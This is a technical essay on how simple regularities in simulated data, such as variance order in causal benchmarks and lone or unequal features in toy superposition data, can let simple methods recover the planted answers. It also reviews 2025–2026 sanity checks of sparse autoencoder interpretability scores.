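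A method that minimizes squared error would have the same problem, since for an isolated pair it points the arrow towards the variable with the higher variance. Lohse and Wahl tried to run DYNOTEARS on the river data, but it had not converged after several hours. So no test has yet shown how a continuous structure learner performs on real data with a strongly reversed order.

They suggest that variance falls because rivers get wider and drain larger areas downstream, which dampens the effect of extreme flows. The Colorado data cover only parts of a river, which may explain their weaker pattern.

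They found the opposite combination in data from the Causal Chambers, two computer-controlled testbeds: a wind tunnel and a tunnel with light sources and sensors. Across 17 data sets, varsortability ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 and R²-sortability from 0.01 to 0.46. They attribute this to experimenters controlling the variables at the start of the causal order, while turbulence and other noise accumulate further along. This would raise the variance of late variables and make them harder to predict.

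Units may also contribute to the high varsortability. The devices record quantities as different as air pressure and light intensity, and physics doesn't determine which should have the larger numbers. But units cannot explain the low R²-sortability, which fits the argument by Herman and colleagues that a common cause with many effects should be easy to predict.

In the usual simulations, variance and R² both tend to rise along the causal order. In all four river data sets and all 17 chamber data sets, one rises and the other falls. Of the real data sets considered here, only the Sachs data have both varsortability and R²-sortability above 0.5, and their variance pattern is weak.

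### The graphs themselves

Sortability by relatives depends only on the graph, so researchers can calculate it without measurements. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* reports it for networks from bnlearn, a public software collection, and for an industrial production line.

| Graph | Variables | Arrows | Sortability by relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
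| Sachs | 11 | 17 | 0.50 |
| Asia | 8 | 8 | 0.69 |
| Alarm | 37 | 46 | 0.86 |
| Andes | 223 | 338 | 0.96 |
| Five production stations | 6 to 34 | 7 to 77 | 0.68 to 0.90 |
| Full production line | 98 | 485 | 0.96 |

The Sachs network has the minimum value of 0.50. A rise along just one of its 17 arrows would give 0.53, so the number of relatives contains no information about the direction of any arrow in this network. In the full production line, sorting by number of relatives and breaking ties at random would reverse only about 19 of 485 arrows.

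Density alone does not explain the differences. The Sachs and Andes networks both have about 1.5 arrows per variable, but their values are near opposite ends of the possible range. Andes is 20 times larger, and the larger graphs in the table generally have higher values.

Some of these graphs are weak evidence about nature. Sprinkler and Asia are small teaching examples. Experts built Alarm to monitor patients and Andes to model what physics students know, so both reflect how those experts chose to describe a system.

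The measurements on real data have similar limits, covering only one protein network, two river systems and two laboratory devices. Researchers do not agree on the reference network for the protein data. For the rivers, Lohse and Wahl treat the direction of flow as the causal direction but acknowledge that high water downstream can hold back water further up. The graphs of the laboratory devices are the most certain because people designed the mechanisms, but the designers also chose what to control and measure. Five systems are too few to estimate how common either pattern is.

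### Artifact or assumption

The researchers who built the newer simulators treated the variance order as an artifact to remove, with good reason. Reisach and colleagues stressed in 2021 that the order depends on units, and added in 2023 that steadily growing variances would eventually give variables late in the causal order implausible values.

Kugler and colleagues propose treating sortability as an assumption like any other. They see no agreed principle for rejecting it while accepting other untestable assumptions. They ask why researchers should work to remove sortability from benchmarks instead of using it, and they cite the river and chamber data as evidence that it can be a real property of a system.

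Their main example of an inconsistent standard is the preference for faithfulness over a less familiar alternative, covariance-faithfulness, which requires every zero correlation or partial correlation, instead of every independence, to come from the graph. To show that the first does not imply the second, they use the model

X₁ = N₁, X₂ = X₁ + N₂, X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃,

with non-Gaussian noise of variance 1. Substituting gives X₂ = N₁ + N₂ and X₃ = N₁ − N₂ + N₃. The contributions of N₁ and N₂ to the covariance of X₂ and X₃ cancel, so the two variables are uncorrelated. They are still dependent because the noise is not Gaussian. Faithfulness therefore holds and covariance-faithfulness fails. A second example shows the reverse. Neither assumption is more basic than the other, yet most of the theory uses only faithfulness.

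This is a fair criticism of how the field chooses its assumptions, and the equal-variance theorem strengthens it. Equal noise variances also depend on the units, so anyone who rejects varsortability because it depends on them should also doubt an assumption that researchers have accepted for years. The 2021 paper makes the same comparison and allows that researchers might use varsortability if they can justify assumptions about the scale. The two papers' positions are closer than the words "artifact" and "assumption" suggest, and Sebastian Weichwald co-wrote both.

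The argument is weaker as a defence of existing benchmarks. If a paper states the assumption that variances must rise, high scores on raw simulated data are fair evidence about such data but poor evidence about measurements in arbitrary units. Many benchmark papers never stated the assumption.

### Whether removing one artifact installs another

Kugler and colleagues also argue that a new simulator replaces one artifact with another. They cite internal standardization, which reduces the effective weights. In the running example's chain, the second weight falls from 1.5 to 0.83.

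Smaller weights bring a model closer to violating faithfulness. Near a violation, effects nearly cancel or vanish, and a dependence the graph implies may be too weak to detect in a finite sample. Strong faithfulness excludes these cases by requiring every dependence the graph implies to exceed a fixed threshold. According to Kugler and colleagues, internally standardized models are more likely to violate this requirement.

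Internal standardization can weaken the dependence between distant variables. In a longer version of the running example, a ten-variable chain with weights of 1.5 and noise variances of 1, the correlation between the first and last variables is 0.75 with ordinary standardization. With internal standardization, every neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.83, so the correlation between the first and last variables is 0.83⁹, or about 0.19.

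In Kugler and colleagues' experiment, FLOP, the search method that did well on random graphs, performed only slightly worse on internally standardized data. Ormaniec and colleagues had found that PC, which relies on detecting dependences, improved considerably under internal standardization. The settings may explain the difference. Ormaniec and colleagues used sparse graphs and weights of up to 2, which make some relationships nearly deterministic under ordinary standardization. Kugler and colleagues used denser graphs and default weights of at most 1, so their data probably had fewer such relationships for internal standardization to prevent.

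Other repairs provide mixed support for the argument. Fixing the share of variance due to noise at one half introduced a new pattern, because it made R² fall along the causal order. But the pattern in the number of relatives was already present in the random graphs, and the newer simulators did not remove it.

The general claim that researchers can only move artifacts, never eliminate them, is a conjecture. Kugler and colleagues base it on the argument that any restriction on the models in a benchmark favours some methods over others. This is plausible, but some restrictions are more serious than others. A small loss of accuracy for FLOP distorts a comparison much less than a variance order that lets a dozen lines of code match the leading methods.

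One recommendation is to vary an assumption gradually to see where a method fails. The 2021 experiment with ten-node graphs had already varied varsortability in this way, and sorting by variance was no better than a random order when varsortability was between 0.33 and 0.66. The Sachs data and two of the four river data sets fall within that range. A user would therefore need a reason to expect a strong pattern and would need to know its direction.

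### What could justify the assumption

A user cannot calculate the sortability of a new data set without knowing its graph, so any justification for relying on sortability must come from elsewhere. Lohse and Wahl think sorting by rising or falling variance may be reasonable when there is a physical argument for that direction. They add that someone who knows the physics this well may not need causal discovery.

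The river problem is an exception. A hydrologist may know that extreme flows vary less downstream without knowing where the stations are. All the stations record the same kind of quantity, so their variances are comparable, and the hydrologist could defensibly estimate their order by sorting them from highest to lowest variance. A pattern seen in one river might still not hold in another, since varsortability was 0.07 for the Danube but 0.43 for the upper Colorado.

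The argument is much harder to make when the variables have different units. A researcher can then choose each variable's units to put the variances in any order, including the exact reverse of the causal order, without adding any information about the system.

R² avoids this problem, but it depends on which variables a researcher measures. In the running example, R² is 0.91 for X₂ and 0.88 for X₃, which is the wrong order. If the researcher also measures an effect of X₃, again with a weight of 1.5 and a noise variance of 1, the R² of X₃ rises to 0.96 and the order becomes correct. Measurement noise can also lower a variable's R², and taking logarithms can raise or lower it.

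These objections are weaker than the one about units. Measuring another variable provides new information, so the answer may reasonably change. A claim that R² rises is at least about a particular set of measured variables, and evidence from similar systems could support or contradict it. But the existing evidence does not support assuming by default that R² rises, since R²-sortability was 0.61 to 0.95 for the rivers and below 0.5 for every chamber data set.

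Sorting by relatives requires no assumption about direction, because an effect can never have fewer relatives than its cause. If the pattern is absent, as in the Sachs network, the true counts are tied and the order is a random guess. The remaining risk is that weak correlations or an unmeasured common cause will distort the estimated counts.

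## What toy superposition data could give away about their planted features

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks look for features, the properties of an input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Nobody has a correct list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers often test their methods on artificial data with planted features. These data could contain shortcuts to the answer, as the variances did in simulated causal graphs. Researchers have tested some of the possible shortcuts in experiments, but the only evidence for others is a calculation from the generator's settings.

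### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, the activations, which form a vector with one dimension per number. A common hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions:

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x_n d_n.

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and x_i is its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent.

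Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. In the smallest example, two features share one dimension, with directions d₁ = 1 and d₂ = −1, so a positive activation indicates the first feature and a negative activation indicates the second. If both are active, they partly or fully cancel, but this seldom matters when both are rare. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of recovering the two features' strengths from the activation. As the features become rarer, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers almost all the variance of both, while any linear readout misses at least half.

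A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions. Its encoder computes a strength for each entry in a dictionary of directions, and its decoder adds up the directions with those strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b), ĥ = W_dec f.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the simplest version, training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j f_j, where the second term pushes most strengths f_j to zero, much as the lasso does with regression coefficients. The columns of W_dec are the learned directions, and researchers hope each one matches a feature of the network.

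### Three generators

A toy superposition generator makes artificial activations by multiplying known feature directions by random sparse strengths and adding the results. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) drew a vector x of n strengths, each zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. They trained a small network to compress x into m dimensions and rebuild it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The feature directions are the columns of W, which are learned during training. Their experiments included 20 features in 5 dimensions, 80 in 20, and 400 in 30.

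When most features were active at once, the network kept only the m most important ones and gave each its own dimension. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, in regular arrangements such as pentagons and pairs pointing in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues were studying when superposition occurs, not testing methods for undoing it.

A 2022 SAE test used data generated from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, without training a toy model to produce it. About five features were active in each sample, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were active more often than others, and the generator introduced correlations. With suitable settings, a simple SAE recovered almost all the directions.

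In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger generator, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at a time. The feature directions start as random unit vectors, and an optimization step then reduces their overlap. The probability of being active ranges from 0.4 for the most common features to 0.0005 for the rarest. Some features depend on others. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

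### Scoring the recovered directions

The early SAE test measured success by mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each of the G planted directions d_g, the score takes the similarity of the closest learned direction w_j, and then averages:

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(w_j, d_g).

Perfect recovery gives a score of 1, but guessing also scores above 0. The expected score is about 0.19 for 512 random guesses in 256 dimensions, and about 0.76 for 20 random guesses in five dimensions, the size of one of the toy models. A score of 0.8 is therefore barely better than guessing in that toy model, though it would be impressive in 256 dimensions.

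Under MMCS, one learned direction can also be the best match for several planted ones, and extra learned directions don't lower the score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead pair learned and planted directions one to one and average the absolute similarity of the pairs. Neither score measures how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations, and reconstruction can be a poor guide to recovery. On SynthSAEBench data, one SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explained 84 percent of the variance but had an MMCS of only 0.44.

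### Samples with one active feature

When only feature i is active, the activation vector is x_i d_i, which points along the planted direction d_i. Dividing the vector by its length leaves d_i. If many samples have only one active feature, a clustering method such as K-means, which groups nearby points and returns the centre of each group, could find the directions without separating any mixtures.

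For n independent features that are each active with probability p, the share of non-empty samples with exactly one active feature is

n p (1 − p)^(n−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^n].

| Number of features | Activation probability | Average number active | Share with exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 58% |
| 512 | about 0.01 | 5 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.03% |

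The row with five features matches a model in which Elhage and colleagues found that the features formed a pentagon. The row with 512 features approximates the early SAE test but leaves out the correlations and unequal frequencies of that test's features.

Even a tiny share of samples with a lone feature could reveal the planted features if the data contain no noise. Two samples with the same lone feature then point in exactly the same direction, whereas mixtures with continuous random strengths almost never do. In the last row, a million samples would include about 295 with a lone feature, or about three per feature. About 79 percent of the features would appear alone at least twice, so a search for duplicate directions could find them. These figures are calculated, not measured, and even a little noise would rule out exact duplicates. SynthSAEBench should have practically no samples with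 a lone feature, because 34 features are active on average.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyze a simplified SAE with no bias or sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. They prove that as activity becomes extremely rare, and nearly every non-empty sample has a single active feature, the best solution recovers the planted features exactly, provided no two directions have a positive overlap. This is the only best solution if the dictionary has the right size.

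With less sparse data, an SAE can find the right directions but the wrong strengths. In one example, the first feature has its own dimension, while the second and third point in opposite directions. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which puts the strongest feature below the weakest and misses the third entirely.

The guarantee therefore applies to data where clustering should also work. A high score on such data would not show that an SAE can separate features that are active together.

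However, clustering does not strictly need lone features. In *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013) proved that a different clustering method can approximately recover more directions than there are dimensions.

1. Connect any two samples whose inner product exceeds a threshold in absolute value. Such samples probably share an active feature.
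2. Take a connected pair and collect all the samples connected to both.
3. Check whether most pairs within this group are also connected. If so, the whole group probably shares one feature.
4. Find the direction that best fits the group. The shared feature contributes to every sample, while the others vary from sample to sample.

The theorem applies only when the number of active features grows no faster than the fourth root of the number of dimensions, and its constants lower the limit further. For 512 planted directions, the limit is below one active feature, so the theorem does not cover the early SAE test. The theorem shows that the approach can work in principle, but not that it works on common toy data.

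Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*. They planted 75 types of shopping behaviour, such as "dog lover", in 100,000 artificial customers. Each customer combined two to six types in unequal proportions, and a language model wrote a matching purchase history. The researchers averaged text embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) of the purchases and projected the result into 16 to 128 dimensions. They counted a type as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

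K-means recovered close to 80 percent of the types at every size, and tied with the SAE at 16 dimensions. Chance can't explain this, since 75 random directions in 16 dimensions would match only about 6 percent. Every customer had more than one type, but in unequal proportions, so one type probably often dominated and put the customer close to that type's direction. The SAE did better than K-means in larger spaces, but in small spaces its recovery score alone would have been weak evidence for a more complex method.

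### Features with unequal variances

A feature that is active with probability p and otherwise uniform on [0, 1] has a mean of p/2 and a mean square of p/3. Its variance is therefore

p/3 − p²/4.

A feature's variance is 0.0033 at p = 0.01 and 0.0066 at p = 0.02, so a feature that is active twice as often has nearly twice the variance.

Principal component analysis (PCA) could use such differences. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the one with the most variance among all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. If the features are independent with variances v_i, the covariance matrix of the activations is

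Σ_i v_i d_i d_iᵀ.

When the planted directions are perpendicular and their variances all differ, they are exactly the principal components, so PCA would recover every feature without using sparsity. If the variances are equal, as in toy models where all the features have the same sparsity S and unit-length directions, every direction in the space the features span has the same variance, and PCA cannot identify the planted ones.

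This is the closest counterpart to varsortability, because a choice of scale reveals the answer. Rescaling each feature's strength to variance one before adding up the directions would remove the signature (the regularity that the generator leaves and a method can use) without changing the planted directions.

Superposition already prevents PCA from recovering the full set of planted features. In m dimensions, PCA returns at most m directions, all perpendicular to each other, but more than m planted directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose three features in a plane point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and have variances of 3, 2 and 1. The first principal component then lies 15 degrees from the first feature, and the second component lies 15 degrees from the line of the third feature. The second feature is 45 degrees from both components. If the three variances were equal, the data would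 vary equally in every direction in the plane, so the choice of principal components would be arbitrary.

The experiment on shopping behaviour is consistent with this. PCA recovered at most 9 percent of the 75 types, even in 128 dimensions, where it could return a direction for every type. Kozaczuk and colleagues attribute the failure to the overlap between types, since PCA can only return perpendicular directions.

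A few very common features might still stand out. In SynthSAEBench, a feature with an activation probability of 0.4 and a typical strength of 5 has a variance of about 6, while the rarest features have a variance of about 0.008, ignoring the dependencies between features. The activations have a typical length of 28 in 768 dimensions, so their average variance per dimension is about 1. The leading principal components should therefore point roughly towards the most common features, although correlations between features would shift them. If this inference from the settings is right, a method could recover some common features from their variance while missing thousands of rare ones.

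### Independent strengths that are not Gaussian

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the shape of the distributions instead of their variances. It first whitens the data, which gives every direction the same variance. This removes the pattern that PCA uses, much as standardization removes the variance order in causal data. ICA then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible.

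Sparse strengths are far from Gaussian because they are usually zero and occasionally large. One measure of this difference is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian variable, about 16 for a toy feature with p = 0.1, and about 178 for one with p = 0.01.

Adding independent variables brings the result closer to Gaussian. If two perpendicular features have p = 0.01 and equal variances, every direction in their plane has the same variance, so PCA cannot identify the planted ones. But kurtosis is 178 along either feature and only 91 halfway between them, so ICA would find the planted directions.

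Standard ICA also returns at most one direction per dimension, so it can find only some of the features in a superposition. Agarwal and colleagues mention variants with guarantees for larger sets of features.

In the shopping experiment, ICA had an advantage on some measures. Kozaczuk and colleagues tested how well the best single component for each type ranked customers with that type above those without it. In 128 dimensions, ICA scored 0.75, the SAE 0.53 and K-means 0.39. They attribute ICA's result to the generator drawing the types independently, which they say exactly matches ICA's assumption. The match is not quite exact, because each customer's proportions must add up to one, but the explanation is plausible. ICA still recovered fewer types than the SAE at the 0.7 threshold.

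Real language models also have strongly non-Gaussian directions. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to a million activations per layer from each of three models. The resulting components were much less Gaussian than random directions. The directions of published SAEs were also less Gaussian than random ones, even though those SAEs were trained to reconstruct activations and not explicitly to find non-Gaussian directions. When a few components were used to predict known concepts, ICA was competitive with the SAEs and consistently beat PCA. They conclude that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to interpretable directions than variance.

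An ICA method that succeeds on toy data because the feature strengths are non-Gaussian relies on a property that real activations at least partly share. Its success does not establish that real features are independent, which ICA also assumes. A few extreme activations can also make a direction look non-Gaussian, and Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to the same length partly to reduce the influence of such extremes.

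### Nearly orthogonal directions

Random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular. In m dimensions their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√m, or 0.06 for m = 256. This makes it easy to read a feature's strength once its direction is known. Projecting the activation vector onto a unit-length direction d_i gives

h · d_i = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j (d_j · d_i),

where the sum is interference from the other active features. In the early SAE test, interference from five other features has a typical size of 0.08, while the average strength of an active feature is 0.5. A simple threshold on the projection would therefore detect most active features. An SAE's encoder can compute such projections, and its bias can act as the threshold.

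The task is harder in SynthSAEBench. A vector of length 28 typically has a projection of about 1 onto an unrelated direction in 768 dimensions, and active features have an average strength between 4 and 5. A threshold of 3 would catch most of the 34 active features, but it would also produce about 22 false detections per sample from the more than 16,000 inactive ones if the interference were Gaussian. The step that reduces overlap between the directions should lower this number somewhat.

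These estimates assume that positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. In the worst case, the overlaps with k active features all add up, giving interference of about k/√m, so m must grow roughly as k² to keep interference small. According to Shi and colleagues, any single linear readout that must work for every combination of k active features needs m to grow nearly that fast. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of each sample can work with m roughly proportional to k. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a linear readout thus has much more room in the early test, where 5² is far below 256, than in SynthSAEBench, where 34² is above 768.

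Unit length matters when the features also have similar distributions of strengths, because one threshold then works for all of them. In a real network, the threshold that suits a strong feature could miss a weak one. Unit length alone doesn't restrict the data, since doubling a direction's length and halving its strengths leaves the activations unchanged.

The distribution of strengths can also help distinguish active features from interference if it leaves a gap above zero. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues requires nonzero strengths to stay a fixed distance from zero. SynthSAEBench usually has a similar gap, since the strengths of most features vary by only about 0.5 around a mean of 4 to 5, though those of dependent features also vary with other features. Causal benchmarks have a similar gap between zero and the smallest edge weight, which made it safer to delete weak edges. Elhage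 and colleagues use strengths with no gap, so the weakest active features are hard to tell from interference.

Features overlap heavily in some toy data. The trained models of Elhage and colleagues often store two features in opposite directions, which is the largest possible overlap. Projection followed by ReLU works well if only one of the two is active, but the features interfere strongly if both are. How well a simple projection works therefore depends on sparsity as well as on the angles between features.

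### Settings taken from the planted answer

Anyone who trains an SAE must choose its dictionary size and how many directions should be active at once. With toy data, the researcher knows the correct values.

In most of the early SAE test, the dictionary had as many directions as there were planted features. Comparing the results with the planted directions showed that the penalty should be between about 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times too large still recovered nearly all the features, but they needed stronger penalties. The test also included ways to identify good settings without knowing the planted features. These worked on the toy data but gave no clear result for a small language model.

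Kozaczuk and colleagues gave K-means 75 clusters, the true number of types, and adjusted the SAE to match the true average number of active directions. They applied the same average to most of the competing methods. This makes the comparison fairer, but it gives all the methods information that a user would not have.

Both settings can affect which directions an SAE learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect number of active features leads to incorrect features. In one of its experiments, with 50 features in 40 dimensions, the learned directions overlapped least when the number of active directions was roughly correct. This suggests a way to choose the number without knowing its true value. Kozaczuk and colleagues used a similar criterion on their real data. The criterion may work partly because the toy features overlap little, and it could mislead if real features are strongly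 aligned.

Dictionary size matters most when features are correlated. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer directions than there are true features merges correlated features. They think SAEs for language models are almost certainly too small in this sense. A toy test with a full-sized dictionary would therefore leave out a difficulty that users probably face, which is why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using only 4,096 directions for the 16,384 features in SynthSAEBench.

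### Where the comparison with causal graphs breaks down

In both the causal benchmarks and the toy data, a simple method can sometimes find the planted answer from a regularity that the generator happens to produce. A causal order is a single ranking, so one statistic that rises along it can reveal the whole order. Planted features are an unordered set of directions, often of unknown size, so the toy data has no single equivalent of varsortability, and each regularity that could reveal the features needs its own baseline.

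Another difference is that researchers often state that SAEs rely on sparsity, whereas many causal benchmarks never stated that variances had to rise from cause to effect. The training objective includes a sparsity penalty, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe sparse, linear features as the setting for which SAEs were designed. For its proofs, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) limits the number of features per sample and requires nearly perpendicular directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly notes that recovering unique strengths requires low overlap or a comparable condition. In the debate over artifacts and assumptions, sparsity is therefore more like the equal-variance condition than like varsortability.

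The data can identify the planted features only if the feature strengths depart from a Gaussian distribution in some way, so removing every statistical signature of the features would make the test impossible to solve. Suppose the strengths are independent and Gaussian with variance one, and let the columns of D be the planted directions. The activations are then Gaussian with covariance DDᵀ. For any rotation R, the directions DR give the same covariance, because (DR)(DR)ᵀ = DDᵀ, so no method could tell the planted directions from the rotated ones. Linear causal models have a similar ambiguity when the noise is Gaussian, and non-Gaussian noise resolves it.

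Besides making features sparse, a generator may put only one feature in most samples, give all features similar strengths, or spread their directions out at random. Sparsity implies none of these properties, and a method could depend on any of them without its users realizing it. Shi and colleagues point out that recovery on synthetic data is established only for the chosen generator, since the distribution of real features is unknown. They also cite evidence that some quantities in language models follow curves and that some concepts span several dimensions, both of which are absent from toy data with one straight direction per feature.

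Chanin and Garriga-Alonso respond to this problem by treating their benchmark as a minimum requirement. An SAE that fails when every feature is a sparse linear direction will probably fail on a real model too, though it may still fail there after passing the benchmark. This is a sound use of simplified data, but passing is no reason to prefer an SAE over a simpler method that also passes.

Kozaczuk and colleagues tested a less convenient generator by replacing the averaged purchase embeddings with activations from a trained network, where a customer is only approximately a sum of types.

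| Types recovered | Averaged embeddings | Network activations |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 100% | 97% |
| ICA | 95% | 59% |
| K-means | 79% | 52% |

The simpler methods lost much more than the SAE did, so their earlier success depended more on the exact linear structure of the data. The SAE also had four times as many directions as the other two, which may have helped it. The experiment does not show which signature the simpler methods had used.

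A researcher could separate the signatures by changing one at a time: requiring at least two active features in every sample, equalizing the features' variances, making their strengths depend on one another, or drawing their directions in tight groups. Running K-means, PCA and ICA on each version would show how much of the planted structure a simple method can recover, just as sorting by variance showed this for simulated causal graphs.

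## Tests of what interpretability scores depend on, 2025 and 2026

An SAE can score well without finding the planted features, which is a fault in the score. A high score can also reflect a limitation of the data, if the SAE found the features only because the generator made them easy to find. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give strong evidence of the first problem and partial evidence of the second.

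### Good reconstructions without the planted features

The main synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active per sample. It compared four types of SAE:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest directions in each sample.
- BatchTopK keeps the same number on average but lets it vary between samples.
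- JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each direction.
- Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary so that each part can rebuild the activations alone.

Every SAE had the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active directions. In the simpler version of the test, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, where a feature counts as found if a learned direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features, so the data contained enough information to identify nearly all of them.

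Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a related failure in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose one direction at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next. They reduced SynthSAEBench from 1,536 dimensions to 256 in steps, which made the planted directions overlap more. Matching Pursuit then explained more of the variance, but its directions matched the planted ones less well. Its more flexible encoder apparently used accidental overlaps to improve the reconstruction.

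They also trained logistic regression on the true labels to detect each of the 4,096 most common features. It reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The activations therefore contain the information that the SAEs miss, although SAEs are trained without labels, which is harder.

### Scores on language models

Researchers score sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models indirectly because they have no known features to compare with. For an automated interpretability score, a language model describes when a learned direction is active, and the same or another model uses that description to predict where it will be active. Sparse probing measures how well a few directions predict a known concept. Causal editing tests whether changing some directions alters one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others.

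Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores on untrained networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh Gaussian noise in place of its word embeddings.

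On the largest model, automated interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random networks, while the control was close to chance. A network can therefore score high without having learned anything. The gap between the trained and random networks was larger for small models.

The signature here may come from the text itself. Most words are rare, so the inputs are already sparse, and a random network can preserve that structure. To test for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each learned direction's activity spread across different tokens (words or parts of words). The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained networks but tended to stay low in the random ones, where many directions responded to only one or a few tokens. These directions may correspond to real properties of the input, but not to anything the network learned.

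A toy experiment complicates this explanation. SAEs reconstructed data with planted features using far sparser activations than they needed for Gaussian data. The difference nearly disappeared after both data sets passed through a small random network, so random networks may create apparent sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models, and they do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained networks learn.

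*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained language model but prevented part of the SAE from learning. One baseline fixes the decoder at random directions, and another fixes a random encoder. In a third, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one direction | Probing, five directions | Causal editing |
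|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper concludes that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but it compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. Fully trained SAEs were also significantly better in the paper's own tests, in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one direction, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

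The baseline with the best causal editing score is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline can therefore learn a great deal about the features, so its interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for full training, is weaker evidence than the same score from a fixed decoder would be.

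*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used a stricter baseline on Gemma, an SAE with a random encoder and decoder. A threshold kept its average number of active directions the same as in the trained SAE. The random SAE had lower average scores on all six benchmarks tested, but some of its scores were still well above zero. It scored 0.74 on sparse probing, against 0.86 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.79 on automated interpretability, and 0.29 against 0.70 on causal editing.

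A second control shuffled the trained SAE's decoder, so that each dictionary entry had the wrong direction. Three of the six scores, including automated interpretability, hardly changed because they are computed using only the encoder. These scores can show that an SAE responds to a recognizable concept, but not that its decoder direction for that concept is correct.

SAEs trained on other kinds of data can beat a fixed random decoder by a wide margin. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on two sets of vectors that describe places on Earth. With 16 active directions, trained SAEs left 2.7 percent of the variance unexplained in one set, compared with 22 percent for a fixed decoder. In the other set, the figures were 8.4 and 47 percent, and the fixed decoder did about as well as PCA. Learning the directions therefore greatly improved reconstruction, though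 it may not have helped find the true features.

### Features that the generator makes easy to find

The second version of the synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* changed only how often each feature activated. Activation probabilities ranged from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16, while the average number of active features stayed at about 20.

| Share of features recovered | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
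|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7 to 9% |

Unequal feature frequencies made the task harder for TopK but helped the other three methods, which recovered almost only the most common features. Unequal variances produce this pattern, since a common feature contributes more to the variance. The three methods seem to have needed some features to contribute more variance than others.

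The generator's settings also help explain why reconstruction remained good. If the recovered features were the most common ones, 8 percent of the features would account for about 55 percent of all activity, and the 43 percent that TopK recovered would account for about 99 percent. Each feature TopK missed would be active in fewer than about one in 1,000 samples. TopK's recovery rate is therefore better than it looks, at least for someone interested mainly in common features.

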